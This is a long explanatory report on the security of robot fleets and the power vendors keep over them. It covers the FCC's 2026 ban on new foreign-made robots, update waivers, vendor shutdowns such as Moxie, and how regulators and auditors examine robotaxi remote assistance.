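The count of 38 is also generous, and a stricter one would leave out six entries, for a total of 32. The researchers found two of the six by reading code but had no working attack for them, and they inferred a third from a chip's default settings. They saw a fourth only once and couldn't reproduce it. The other two concern privacy law rather than a technical weakness.

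The three robots were also easy targets, with missing or default passwords. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, a harder target. The study is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up the search for basic mistakes, but it reveals little about well-protected robots. However, the tests date from around the end of 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since then.

Faster searches matter particularly for fleets because an attacker only has to find a shared flaw once. If the search takes ten hours, that is six minutes per robot in a fleet of 100 and less than four seconds per robot in a fleet of 10,000. The company can also do this search, and its ten hours of work can protect all 10,000 robots.

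The company can look for flaws before it sells the first robot, and it has the source code, which an outsider has to reconstruct. But the company has to find and repair every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. AI shortens the search more than the repair, which can require tests on real robots, a staged rollout or, for the G1's radio link, new hardware.

Some companies don't want security reports from outsiders. When the researchers contacted Hypershell, it replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Free help from outsiders won't benefit such a company's customers unless the company changes its mind.

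Publishing a flaw has become riskier too. The study cites research in which AI produced working attacks from published descriptions of flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. Owners therefore have less time to install updates before an attack becomes available. Public catalogs of flaws are also falling behind. In 2024, 93.4% of new entries in the main American database went unanalyzed for months. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to register the 38 flaws they found because they doubt that the catalog leads to repairs. Their frustration is understandable, but businesses that check such catalogs before buying a robot won't find these flaws.

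### Have criminals or governments attacked a robot fleet?

In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in people's homes, chased pets with them and used them to shout racist slurs, as Digitpatrox recounts. Researchers had shown that year that a nearby attacker could also turn on the cameras and microphones of Ecovacs robots. The Digitpatrox account doesn't describe control of the whole Ecovacs fleet or link the hackers to a government.

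Researchers and one curious customer gained the wider access in the Hookii, DJI and Unitree cases. Researchers also built Akerbeltz, ransomware for industrial robots, as a demonstration in 2020. As of late 2026, none of these cases is a documented takeover of an entire robot fleet by criminals or a state. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on humanoid robots in 2025.

The public record may be incomplete, because a company can keep an intrusion quiet or fail to notice it. DJI could not rule out a handful of unexplained cases of access. The researchers found that an outside client had stayed connected to Hookii's server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They did not establish whether the client belonged to an employee, another researcher or an intruder.

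## What power does the vendor keep after the sale?

The company that made a robot can control it remotely by design, whereas an intruder must first find a flaw. A closed vendor is a supplier that alone can inspect, repair or change the robot's software and remote services. Such a vendor can change how the robot behaves, restrict where it works, collect its data, refuse repairs, disable it, or end a service it needs. It can do most of this to every robot of a model at once, even years after the sale.

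| Power | What makes it technically possible | What usually entitles the vendor to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Change behavior | The robot installs any software that carries the vendor's signature, and no other | The buyer owns the machine but only has a license for its software, and the license allows updates |
| Restrict where it works | The robot knows its position, and the vendor sets the limits | A license for one country, site or purpose, or a safety rule |
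| Collect data | Telemetry travels over an encrypted connection that the owner can't read | A privacy policy that the owner accepts during setup |
| Refuse repair | New parts work only after the vendor's software approves them | Warranty terms, and copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks |
| Disable | The robot obeys a stop command, or stops when its credentials expire | Terms about theft, misuse or unpaid bills |
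| End a service | Essential functions run on the back end | Terms that let the vendor discontinue the service, or bankruptcy |

A vendor that rents out its robots needs few of these clauses, because it still owns the machines. If a customer stops paying for Agility's humanoids, for example, Agility can end the service and collect the robots. Renting protects the customer from being left with a useless machine, but its warehouse can still lose the robots it relies on, so a long notice period may be worth more to a business than a low price. Large customers can negotiate one, but people who buy a robot vacuum have to accept the standard terms.

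### A robot that outlived its maker

Embodied, a company in Pasadena, California, sold a small talking robot for children called Moxie for $799. Language models on remote servers produced Moxie's side of the conversation. In late 2024, a funding round fell through, and Embodied announced that it was closing, that it couldn't promise refunds and that Moxie would stop working, even though the robots' motors, cameras and speakers were as good as before.

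Embodied's engineers then helped keep the robots working by releasing OpenMoxie, free software that lets owners run a replacement server on a home computer, with a paid OpenAI account to supply the conversation. But each robot needed one last update from Embodied before it would accept the new server. If the company had shut down its servers a few weeks earlier, owners would have had no official way to switch.

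Robots that do more of their computing on board lose less when the vendor shuts down its servers. The German company Vorwerk closed its American vacuum maker Neato in 2023 and promised to keep the servers running for at least five years, but it shut them down in 2025. Neato's vacuums can still clean, but only when someone presses a button on the machine.

### Locked from a distance

The best-known case of remote disabling involves farm machinery, so it is only a comparison for robot fleets. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, CNN reported, citing a local contact. They transported some of the harvesters to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, but the engines wouldn't start because somebody had locked them remotely. Few people objected, but the same kind of command could stop a farmer's own harvester mid-harvest.

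A second comparison is with power inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current. An analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026), mentions a foreign manufacturer that, after a commercial dispute with a distributor, remotely disabled inverters it had already sold.

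The evidence for robots is thinner. Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, blocked his iLife robot vacuum from sending logs to the maker's servers, and some days later it would no longer start. He took it apart, found the trace of a remote command from about the time of the failure, and got the vacuum working again by undoing a change in its startup files. This is one owner's account, and it doesn't establish whether a person at the company or an automatic process sent the command.

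Vendors can also write a restriction into the software in advance, without any remote command. In 2023, the Polish hacker group Dragon Sector reported that trains made by Newag contained code that locked them after they stayed at certain locations, which matched the workshops of competing repair firms. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers. Warehouse robots also track their location and detect which parts they contain, so their makers could do the same.

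### What Oslo found in its buses

Buyers can check for themselves how much access a vendor has. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, took two electric buses into a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them, and examined their connections. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. Both buses had drivers, so this too is an analogy for robots.

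Ruter found that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, for diagnostics and software updates. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no such remote updates. Ruter didn't report that Yutong had ever misused the access.

The test also showed that Ruter could take the Yutong bus offline by removing its SIM card, because all of the bus's outside communication went through one connection. Ruter also planned to set stricter requirements for future purchases and to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before the bus received them. A robot that needs to reach its back-end servers throughout the day would be harder to isolate.

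### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the United States went much further than Oslo and closed its market to new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added them to its Covered List of products that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them, and products on the list can't get it. A group of security agencies convened by the White House had assessed the risk and sent the FCC its finding the day before, and the law then required the FCC to act.

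A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) gives the agencies' two reasons. A foreign country could cut off robots or parts that the American economy needs, and someone could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026), the agencies cited the exposed household robots and the Unitree flaws of the previous months, along with an apparent backdoor that researchers found in Chinese robot dogs in 2025. These were all weaknesses found by researchers or customers, and none was a known attack by a foreign government.

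The think tank FAI's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) lists withheld updates, remote deactivation and physical attacks among the dangers of vendor power. Unitree has stressed that its robots' data stays in the United States, but storing data there does not prevent a company from sending a robot commands. FAI also argues that acting early is cheaper than replacing millions of robots later. That is probably true if the robots would otherwise have to be replaced, but whether they would is disputed.

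The ban covers a robot if it meets all of these conditions:

- It moves on the ground and can operate at a distance from a person.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including its docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation, data collection or remote commands.

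The definition covers humanoids and robot dogs, and an FCC spokesperson confirmed that it also includes robot vacuums, lawnmowers, sidewalk delivery robots and the transport robots in Amazon's warehouses. It excludes cars, and therefore robotaxis, as well as trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

Here, a robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. If an American company builds a humanoid in Ohio from $10,000 worth of parts, including $4,000 worth of imported motors, the robot is foreign-produced because only 60% of its component costs are domestic. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that parts from allied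 countries don't count as domestic.

The ban doesn't affect robots that people already own. Companies can also keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorized earlier, including the Unitree G1 humanoid. Researchers and developers can import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing, though the FCC has proposed to cut the limit to 40. Sales to the federal government are also exempt, so unless another law prevents it, a federal agency can buy a new Chinese robot that a private warehouse can't.

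### Who gets an exemption?

Until 1 January 2028, makers of foreign-produced robots can apply for conditional approval from the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. An application must list every component and its country of origin, the company's owners, its single points of failure and a schedule for moving production to the United States. The department has no deadline for its decision, and the guidance does not provide for an appeal.

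The first approval took six weeks and came on 9 September, when the FCC (2026) exempted four robot platforms from the Swedish company Husqvarna. Schock (2026), in *US-Saugroboter-Bann*, counts 13 exempted manufacturers by 30 October, based on trade reports. Most make industrial or logistics robots, and only one, the Californian company Matic, sells vacuum cleaners. Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs were not among them, but it isn't publicly known whether they had applied. Intel received an exemption for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. More approvals followed in November and on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026).

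Critics cited by The Decoder object that the application has no security questions and covers only where the robot comes from and whether its maker will produce it in America. This is slightly unfair, because applicants also have to name whoever is responsible for software updates and disclose any arrangement that gives a foreign government influence over the company. But Squire Patton Boggs' summary of the required information includes no test of the robot and no description of how the maker protects its signing key or servers, so a company could apparently meet every listed requirement with a badly secured robot.

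American robot makers disagree about the ban. *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes the head of Standard Bots, who strongly supports it. His company, an American manufacturer, had lobbied for such a measure and stands to gain from it. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, expects the ban to slow American startups and researchers by cutting them off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. He also points out that China produces more than 90% of the type of permanent magnet that robot motors need, so a robot built in America can still depend on Chinese supplies. He adds that years of restrictions on Chinese drones haven't produced a competitive American maker of consumer drones.

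Rueben Scriven, a market researcher, thinks the ban will hurt the American humanoid industry more than the Chinese one, because most Chinese humanoid makers haven't entered the American market yet. The ban also applies to American companies that manufacture abroad. Squire Patton Boggs notes that nearly all the evidence behind the ban concerns China, but the ban applies to robots from every country. Exemptions for companies in allied countries may correct this in practice, but those companies still have to plan factories in the United States to qualify.

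### Cars and pending laws

Robotaxis fall under a different rule, the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, which bars cars from using certain software and communications hardware linked to China or Russia. The software prohibitions begin with model year 2027, so they already affect new cars, and the hardware prohibitions begin with model year 2030. The rule doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and the robot ban exempts road vehicles of any weight, so neither applies to heavy driverless trucks. The department has said it will address commercial vehicles separately.

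Congress has been considering two bills called the GUARD Act. One, H.R. 9129, would have security agencies review humanoids and four-legged robots from hostile countries for the Covered List, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). On 22 July, Robbins (2026), on behalf of the robotics and drone trade association AUVSI, urged a House subcommittee to advance it. Six days later, the FCC's action achieved much of the bill's purpose and covered more kinds of robots and more countries.

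The other GUARD Act would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, closing part of the gap that the FCC left for federal purchases. The House passed it on 22 July as part of the annual defense bill, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). By mid-October, the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version of the defense bill, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

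### Should foreign robots still get updates?

The ban could have made existing robots less safe. Since December 2025, the FCC's rules have blocked changes to equipment on the Covered List, including equipment the FCC authorized before listing it. A software update counts as a change, so without an exception, millions of household robots could not legally have received a security patch.

The FCC therefore suspended the prohibition on the same day. Its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lets robots that the agency had already authorized receive software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. The agency had learned from listing foreign drones in December 2025, when it took a month to issue a waiver for their updates. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026) reports that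 the agency extended the waivers for drones and routers to 2029 in May 2026.

Little's law, which gave the length of the queue in the blackout example, also shows what a stop to updates would cost. Suppose that researchers find two serious flaws a year in a robot and that its vendor takes two months to fix each one. The average number of open flaws is then:

2 per year × 1/6 year ≈ 0.33

With updates, the robot has an open flaw at most about a third of the time. Without updates, the flaws accumulate, and after five years the robot has ten. These numbers are invented, and some flaws need physical access or never interest an attacker. But old flaws become easy to exploit once they are published, so a robot without updates gets easier to attack each year.

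Allowing updates is also risky, because the vendor can use the same channel to install anything it likes. The waiver covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", which the FCC interprets to include everything that keeps a device working. Vendors generally don't have to file minor changes with the agency.

A legal ban on updates would be a poor defense against a hostile vendor. The robot would still be connected to the vendor's servers and could carry out commands sent from them, and an FCC rule would be unlikely to deter a company prepared to sabotage its customers. The ban would mainly stop honest vendors from fixing flaws. Closing the channel requires disconnecting the robot, which also means losing whatever those servers provided.

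Ruter's plan to inspect updates before they reach a bus keeps the repairs but takes away the vendor's ability to change every machine without warning. Inspection delays repairs, which is dangerous if attackers are already using the flaw, and inspectors may miss a well-hidden change. A transport authority can employ inspectors, but a family with a robot vacuum can't, so someone else would have to inspect updates for all the owners of that model.

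Stores can keep selling the older models indefinitely, but the waiver guarantees updates only until the start of 2029. Someone who buys a robot in December 2028 and keeps it for five years is guaranteed updates for only the first month. The FCC will probably extend the waiver, as it did for drones and routers, but Squire Patton Boggs notes that the agency has tied the waiver to a rulemaking that had not yet begun.

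### Does it matter where the robot comes from?

Governments have legal power over vendors that nobody else has. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the authorities within two days. So a Chinese vendor that wants to protect its foreign customers may be unable to refuse an order or to keep a flaw from the government until it is fixed. Robert Little, a robotics adviser whom Demaitre interviewed, says this seems to be the reason for not simply banning individual companies.

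The concern is particularly serious for fleets because a government could order several vendors to stop their robots on the same day, in the middle of a conflict, whereas bankruptcies and mistakes do harm at random times. Spreading the risk over three Chinese brands would not protect a buyer from such an order. American law also gives the United States government powers over American vendors, so a European or Chinese buyer of American robots has a similar reason to worry.

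But the place of production is a rough guide to who controls a robot. The table applies the FCC's test to five invented ones.

| Robot | Can it be newly authorized without an exemption? | Who can change or stop it remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| New model built in China, with servers in China | No | A company in China |
| New model built in Ohio with 70% American parts, but with software and servers from abroad | Yes | A company abroad |
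| New model built in Germany that connects only to its owner's computer | No | Its owner |
| Chinese model that the FCC authorized in 2025 | It doesn't need to be; sales continue | A company in China |
| New model built in Ohio with 70% American parts and American servers | Yes | An American company |

The FCC's test would not stop the second robot, though other rules might. The test is based on where the maker builds the robot and what the parts cost. The connected-vehicle rule is more relevant to the vendor's power after the sale, because it covers software and communications hardware and depends on who supplies them.

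The vendor's ownership can also change after the sale. iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba vacuum, went bankrupt in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer, Picea, took it over. A family that had chosen an American brand to avoid a Chinese vendor then had a Chinese-owned one.

The domestic robot in the last row is also vulnerable to a fleet-wide failure. Embodied was American, and so were the companies behind the San Francisco stoppages, the school bus release and the faulty CrowdStrike file. Excluding foreign vendors makes a fleet-wide failure ordered by a foreign government less likely, but it does nothing about bankruptcy, stolen keys, bad updates or new terms. It may increase the damage from these if it leaves American buyers with only two or three suppliers.

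### Can owners get by without the vendor?

Vendors have a good argument for keeping control. When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, as DJI and Unitree did, it protects every customer at once. Without signature checks, an owner could install software that raises the force limits on a humanoid, which would endanger other people. If the robot then hurts somebody, the injured person may sue the manufacturer.

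This supports fast updates and signed software more strongly than it supports giving the vendor sole control over both. A robot could, for instance, also accept software signed with a second key, held by its owner or a repair company the owner trusts. Thieves could steal that key too, but if it were issued for one warehouse's robots, it would work only on those.

Customers have three main ways to become less dependent on the vendor. The easiest to agree on in a contract is an open interface, a published set of commands that lets other companies' software direct the robot. VDA 5050, a German industry standard, provides one for warehouse transport robots, so one control system can manage several brands. If a vendor's control software fails or becomes too expensive, the customer can replace it and keep the robots. The interface doesn't let anyone repair the firmware, though, and without a proper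 login it gives intruders another way in.

The second option is to deposit the source code with a neutral third party, which releases it to customers if the vendor closes or abandons the product. Businesses have long done this with ordinary software. To update a robot, customers also need the tools that turn the code into firmware, and either the signing key or a way to make the robots trust a new one. Without these, they can find a fault in the code but can't install a fix. The vendor has to keep the deposit current, and somebody should occasionally try to build working software from it. Even then, a customer needs engineers who understand the code and money for replacement servers, which is realistic for a warehouse with 200 robots but not for one household.

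Local operation reduces the vendor's power the most, because the robot then needs no outside server for its basic work. Volunteers have written Valetudo, free software that replaces the vendor's cloud service on some robot vacuums and keeps their maps at home. Installing it can require opening the vacuum, and the owner loses the vendor's app and some of the vendor's support. A local robot also can't improve using data from the rest of the fleet, and its owner has to find out about security flaws and fix them. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner, but local operation would make little sense for a robotaxi, which depends on its back end for every booking.

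## Who can check a fleet from outside?

Road safety agencies, state regulators, hired auditors and security researchers all check parts of robot fleets from outside. None of them routinely tests whether a whole fleet could fail at once. Such a test would require information that companies rarely share, such as how long their cars wait for help on the worst evening of the year.

### What would an auditor need to see?

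An inspector with a single robot can measure how quickly it brakes, whether it stops for a person and how well it protects its keys. The results also apply to other robots of the same model running the same software, but the next update may invalidate them. Taking the robot apart won't reveal how many remote agents are on duty, who can sign an update or what happens if the back end fails.

An independent audit is an examination by people the operator does not control, with enough access to test the operator's claims. To audit a fleet, they would need records of which robots ran each software version, what changed in each version and how the operator tested the changes. If unexpected stops become more common after a release, but only in the robots that received it, the release is the likely cause.

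Auditors would also need logs of updates and remote commands, with the names of the people who ordered and approved each one. Such a log can expose an employee who skipped the staged rollout. However, the company keeps the log and could edit it before the auditors arrive. To guard against this, the company could send a regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the log later. It can't prove that the company logged everything, so auditors should also compare the log with outside records, such as emergency calls.

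A list of the fleet's suppliers, such as cloud providers and mobile carriers, is useful, but the company may be wrong about what its robots can do without them. Auditors could test this by disconnecting a few parked robots. They could also have the company simulate the loss of a remote assistance center at the request volume of a busy evening, when the other centers have the least spare capacity.

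Average wait times are a poor measure of how remote assistance performs under heavy demand. Suppose agents answer 50 requests a minute, or about 6.5 million over a 90-day quarter, after an average wait of 10 seconds. If 2,000 of those requests wait 20 minutes each on one bad evening, the quarterly average rises only to about 10.4 seconds. Auditors therefore need the longest waits, along with the number of requests and agents at the time.

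Quarterly totals don't show whether failures were simultaneous. A company whose cars stop ten times a day and one whose cars stop 900 times on a single evening both report 900 stops for the quarter. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the time, place, duration and cause of each stop. Small clusters of stops deserve particular attention because failures of a whole fleet are too rare to provide much evidence, while 20 robots that stop for the same reason may have a fault that could stop thousands.

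### What have companies disclosed?

Waymo at first refused to say how many of its cars had stalled in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, the company's representative told the California Public Utilities Commission at a conference on 9 January 2026 that this information raised "trade secret" concerns. Three weeks later, Waymo gave the commission a public count of 1,593 stops. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it was not giving up its confidentiality claims over similar data in its quarterly reports. Publishing the number can't have posed much competitive danger if Waymo was willing to do it so soon.

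Baidu has disclosed less about the Wuhan stoppage of March 2026. On 2 April, a city transport official said the authorities would publish the findings of their investigation, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By 5 September, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had published neither a specific cause nor details of its repairs. On 27 November, Huxiu reported that Apollo Go was testing cars in one Wuhan district before a phased return to commercial service, but still gave no cause for the stoppage.

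Apollo Go changed its terms of service. Since 18 August, passengers who book a ride have accepted network failures, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, FintecDaily reports.

In the broadest attempt to get answers, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that develop driverless vehicles on 3 February 2026. Waymo and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied on 17 February. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Zoox and Tesla replied in March.

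| Markey's questions | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nine questions on the role of remote staff, remote driving, staff abroad, licenses, screening, sobriety, cybersecurity, logging and training | All seven companies answered, in varying detail and sometimes only after a follow-up |
| Where remote staff work and how many there are | All gave at least the country; only Waymo gave a number, about 70 on duty worldwide |
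| Average and worst-case delays | Five gave at least one figure, some only after a follow-up; Aurora and Tesla gave none |
| How often vehicles ask for help and how often the answer changes their plan | No company gave a figure |
| Crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part | Motional said it had none; Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential; the others gave no direct answer |
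| Internal policies, including staffing ratios and plans for a lost connection | No company supplied a copy |

The companies were thus most open about individual employees and least open about the load on the whole system. Motional revealed that unusual static obstacles now account for about 6% of its remote interactions, down from about 90% in 2022. But the total number of interactions is unknown, so readers can't tell how often the cars need help. Waymo listed staffing ratios among its confidential information, though anyone can work out a rough ratio from other numbers in the same letter.

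Markey asked how long it takes for a person to start dealing with a request. The companies mainly gave the time a signal takes to cross the network instead, which is a fraction of a second. Waymo added that the average time to an answer is "a matter of seconds", but no company gave its longest wait for a person, which matters far more in a blackout than the network delay.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the senator's office, also concentrates on network delays, and criticizes Waymo for the extra 100 milliseconds it takes to reach its agents abroad. This criticism is weak, because the agents don't steer or brake. The office is more convincing when it disputes the companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It cites an investigation by the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after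 a remote agent gave it incorrect information, something the companies' general assurances would not have revealed.

None of the 14 questions was directly about what happens when hundreds of vehicles need help at the same time, but Zoox volunteered part of an answer. It said it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer work to another center. Waymo said it automatically reassigns work if a center has an outage, and an auditor could test both companies' claims.

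No federal standard covers remote assistance. On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to investigate, and that he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements.

### How far do the existing checks reach?

| Check | Who pays | Access | What the public sees | Fleet-wide failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports to NHTSA | Taxpayers fund the agency; companies pay for their own reporting | Reports that the companies write; the agency can demand more | Most of each report, without personal or confidential details | Only if it leads to crashes |
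| California's stoppage reports | The state regulator pays for its reviews; companies pay for their own reporting | Quarterly data from the companies | Potentially little, since companies can claim confidentiality | Yes in principle, because the reports count stops |
| TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance | Not disclosed; companies usually pay their own auditors | Policies, practices and a site visit of several days | Waymo's summary | Not mentioned |
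| Independent security researchers | The researchers, their employers or rewards from robot makers | Usually robots they can buy, without company records | Usually detailed findings | They can show how many robots an intruder could reach, but not how well the company would recover |

According to NHTSA, its crash-reporting order has applied since 2021, and the current version took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those that send someone to a hospital or trigger an airbag. They must list less serious crashes of driverless vehicles in a monthly report. If another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi and the expected damage is $1,000 or less, the company may not have to report the crash at all.

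The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a mass stoppage without collisions. If other drivers hit some of the stopped cars, NHTSA receives separate crash reports and has to notice the connection. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because this would increase the companies' workload, which it estimates at 19,208 hours a year. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for defects. Crash reports are a sensible way to find defects, but a company can have too few remote agents even if its cars have no defects.

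The software version would help investigators and the public connect crashes with a common cause. But companies could ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential under an earlier version of the order, according to the law firm Buchalter's summary, *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023): the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for. Waymo and Zoox say they don't ask to keep their descriptions confidential. The consumer group Consumer Reports also complains in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the 2025 changes did little about companies that report too few crashes.

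So far, the public has learned more about faulty robotaxi software from recalls than from crash reports. A recall filing must describe the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy, which is why the public knows so much about Waymo's school bus release. But a company files one only after deciding, sometimes under pressure from the regulator, that its vehicles have a safety defect.

California's stoppage reports are closer to what a fleet audit needs, because the state counts stoppages whether or not there was a collision. But the reports are slow, and Waymo wants operators with at least three years of driverless service to file them once a year instead of every quarter. The commission might then learn of a January stoppage a year later. Waymo also opposed a requirement to report how long passengers wait for customer support, arguing that it was premature.

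TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has had much better access than the public. Its auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site for Waymo's cars, watching training and daily operations. They also examined cybersecurity and checked whether Waymo's agents only advise the cars. Waymo (2025) announced that its program followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human driver, and had previously evaluated its program for first responders.

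About a month after the announcement, the blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote agents. The audit may still have been right, since agents can be well trained and follow every procedure but be too few to handle a citywide power cut. However, Waymo's description of the audit doesn't include a test of a sudden surge in requests, and the company didn't publish any weaknesses the auditors found.

The choice of standard also matters. The best practice comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions. It makes sense to involve the people who know most about remote assistance, but they work for these companies and so have an interest in a standard that their companies can meet.

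Security researchers are the most independent of these outsiders, though some sell security products. They have found shared keys and missing ownership checks that neither regulation nor certification had revealed. Their method works best for robots anyone can buy. A researcher can take apart a robot vacuum at home, but Waymo doesn't sell its robotaxis, and testing its servers without permission could be a crime.

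### Approving a product that keeps changing

Product approval traditionally applies to a fixed design. An authority or the manufacturer checks a sample, and the factory has to keep making the same thing. With remote updates, a robot can behave quite differently a year after its approval. If every update needed a full new approval, urgent repairs would take months, but never requiring one would soon make the original approval mean little.

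United Nations and European rules require a review of how a company manages changes, but they require a new assessment only when a change is important enough.

| Rule | Robots covered | Dates | When the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 (cybersecurity) and 156 (software updates) | Road vehicles, including robotaxis, in countries that apply the rules | In force since January 2021; compulsory in the EU for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024 | The manufacturer must check whether an update affects an approved system and, if necessary, have the approval extended |
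| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected robots sold in the EU, including vacuums, lawnmowers, humanoids and warehouse robots, but not approved road vehicles | In force since December 2024; reporting duties from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | A change needs a new assessment if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose |
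| EU Machinery Regulation | Industrial and warehouse robots, lawnmowers and most humanoids, but not road vehicles or household vacuums | Applies from 20 January 2027; a correction moved the date back from 14 January | A change needs a new assessment if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and the machine needs new protective measures as a result |

Under the UN rules, an authority certifies the manufacturer's procedures for up to three years. The manufacturer must keep records of its updates, be able to identify the vehicles each one affects, and report to the authority at least once a year on the attacks it has detected. Regulation 155 covers attacks on back-end servers, including attacks that interrupt a service the vehicles need. It doesn't cover whether the company has enough remote agents to handle a blackout.

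The UN rules have no legal force in San Francisco or Wuhan, because neither the United States nor China has joined the agreement behind them. China has had similar national standards since January 2026. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can intervene if it finds a defect. California's utilities commission has a separate rule for driverless taxi services. As Waymo noted in a filing about its expansion, the rule applies when an operator plans a change that would "materially affect" its passenger safety plan. A new driving program may or may not have that effect.

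The Cyber Resilience Act, unusually, covers part of the back end. If a robot needs the manufacturer's remote data processing for one of its functions, that processing counts as part of the product. The law would therefore cover a flaw like the one in DJI's servers, even if the vacuum cleaner itself was secure. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. For most robots, however, manufacturers may assess their own compliance with the security requirements, and their reports to the authorities are not public.

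The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring the update log that an auditor would want. Machines must keep a five-year record of the safety software versions installed after the sale, and national authorities can ask for it if they give a reason. The record could help them find out whether an update preceded an accident. But it only has to cover safety software, so it may not include a task software change that sends every robot in a warehouse into the same aisle.

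These laws deal mainly with defects and attacks, but a mass stoppage can occur even when every machine complies with its approval and nobody attacks it. A draft Chinese standard addresses this more directly. According to Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), it would require an automated driving system to handle a situation reasonably by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. An inspector can test one car by cutting its connection, but would need a simulation to learn what happens when a thousand cars all look for parking at once.

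China's proposed road safety law would also give companies a reason to disclose their records. Under the draft, a manufacturer that blames something other than the automated system for a traffic violation would have to prove that claim, FintecDaily reports.

### Are the reasons for secrecy convincing?

Companies have three main arguments for withholding fleet data: competition, security and the danger that raw numbers will mislead people.

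The competitive argument has some merit. If Waymo published its requests per mile for every city and month, rivals could see how fast its software was improving and where it still performed poorly. Waymo warned of "significant and unfair competitive harm" on these grounds in its letter to Markey. A total for one unusual evening reveals much less, and old data is much less useful to competitors. Waiting six or twelve months to publish would protect most of what a company can reasonably want to keep secret.

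Security is a good reason to keep some details from the public, including where a company stores its signing keys and how it authenticates remote staff. Even the workload that overloads the agents might be useful to an attacker, who could try to confuse enough cars to create it. Nuro told Markey that detailed public answers could create security vulnerabilities. But this argument hardly applies to the number of cars that stopped last winter or to the cause of a failure that the company has already repaired. It also doesn't justify withholding information from an auditor who is bound to secrecy.

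Raw counts can mislead. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so the number of requests overstates how much the cars depend on people. May Mobility objects that companies don't measure these counts in the same way. More detail would address both problems. A company could report how many requests its cars made, how many an agent answered and how many cars stood still in the meantime. A regulator could define each term, as California did for stoppages. California's definition may be imperfect, but Waymo can report the number and explain what is wrong with it instead of withholding it.

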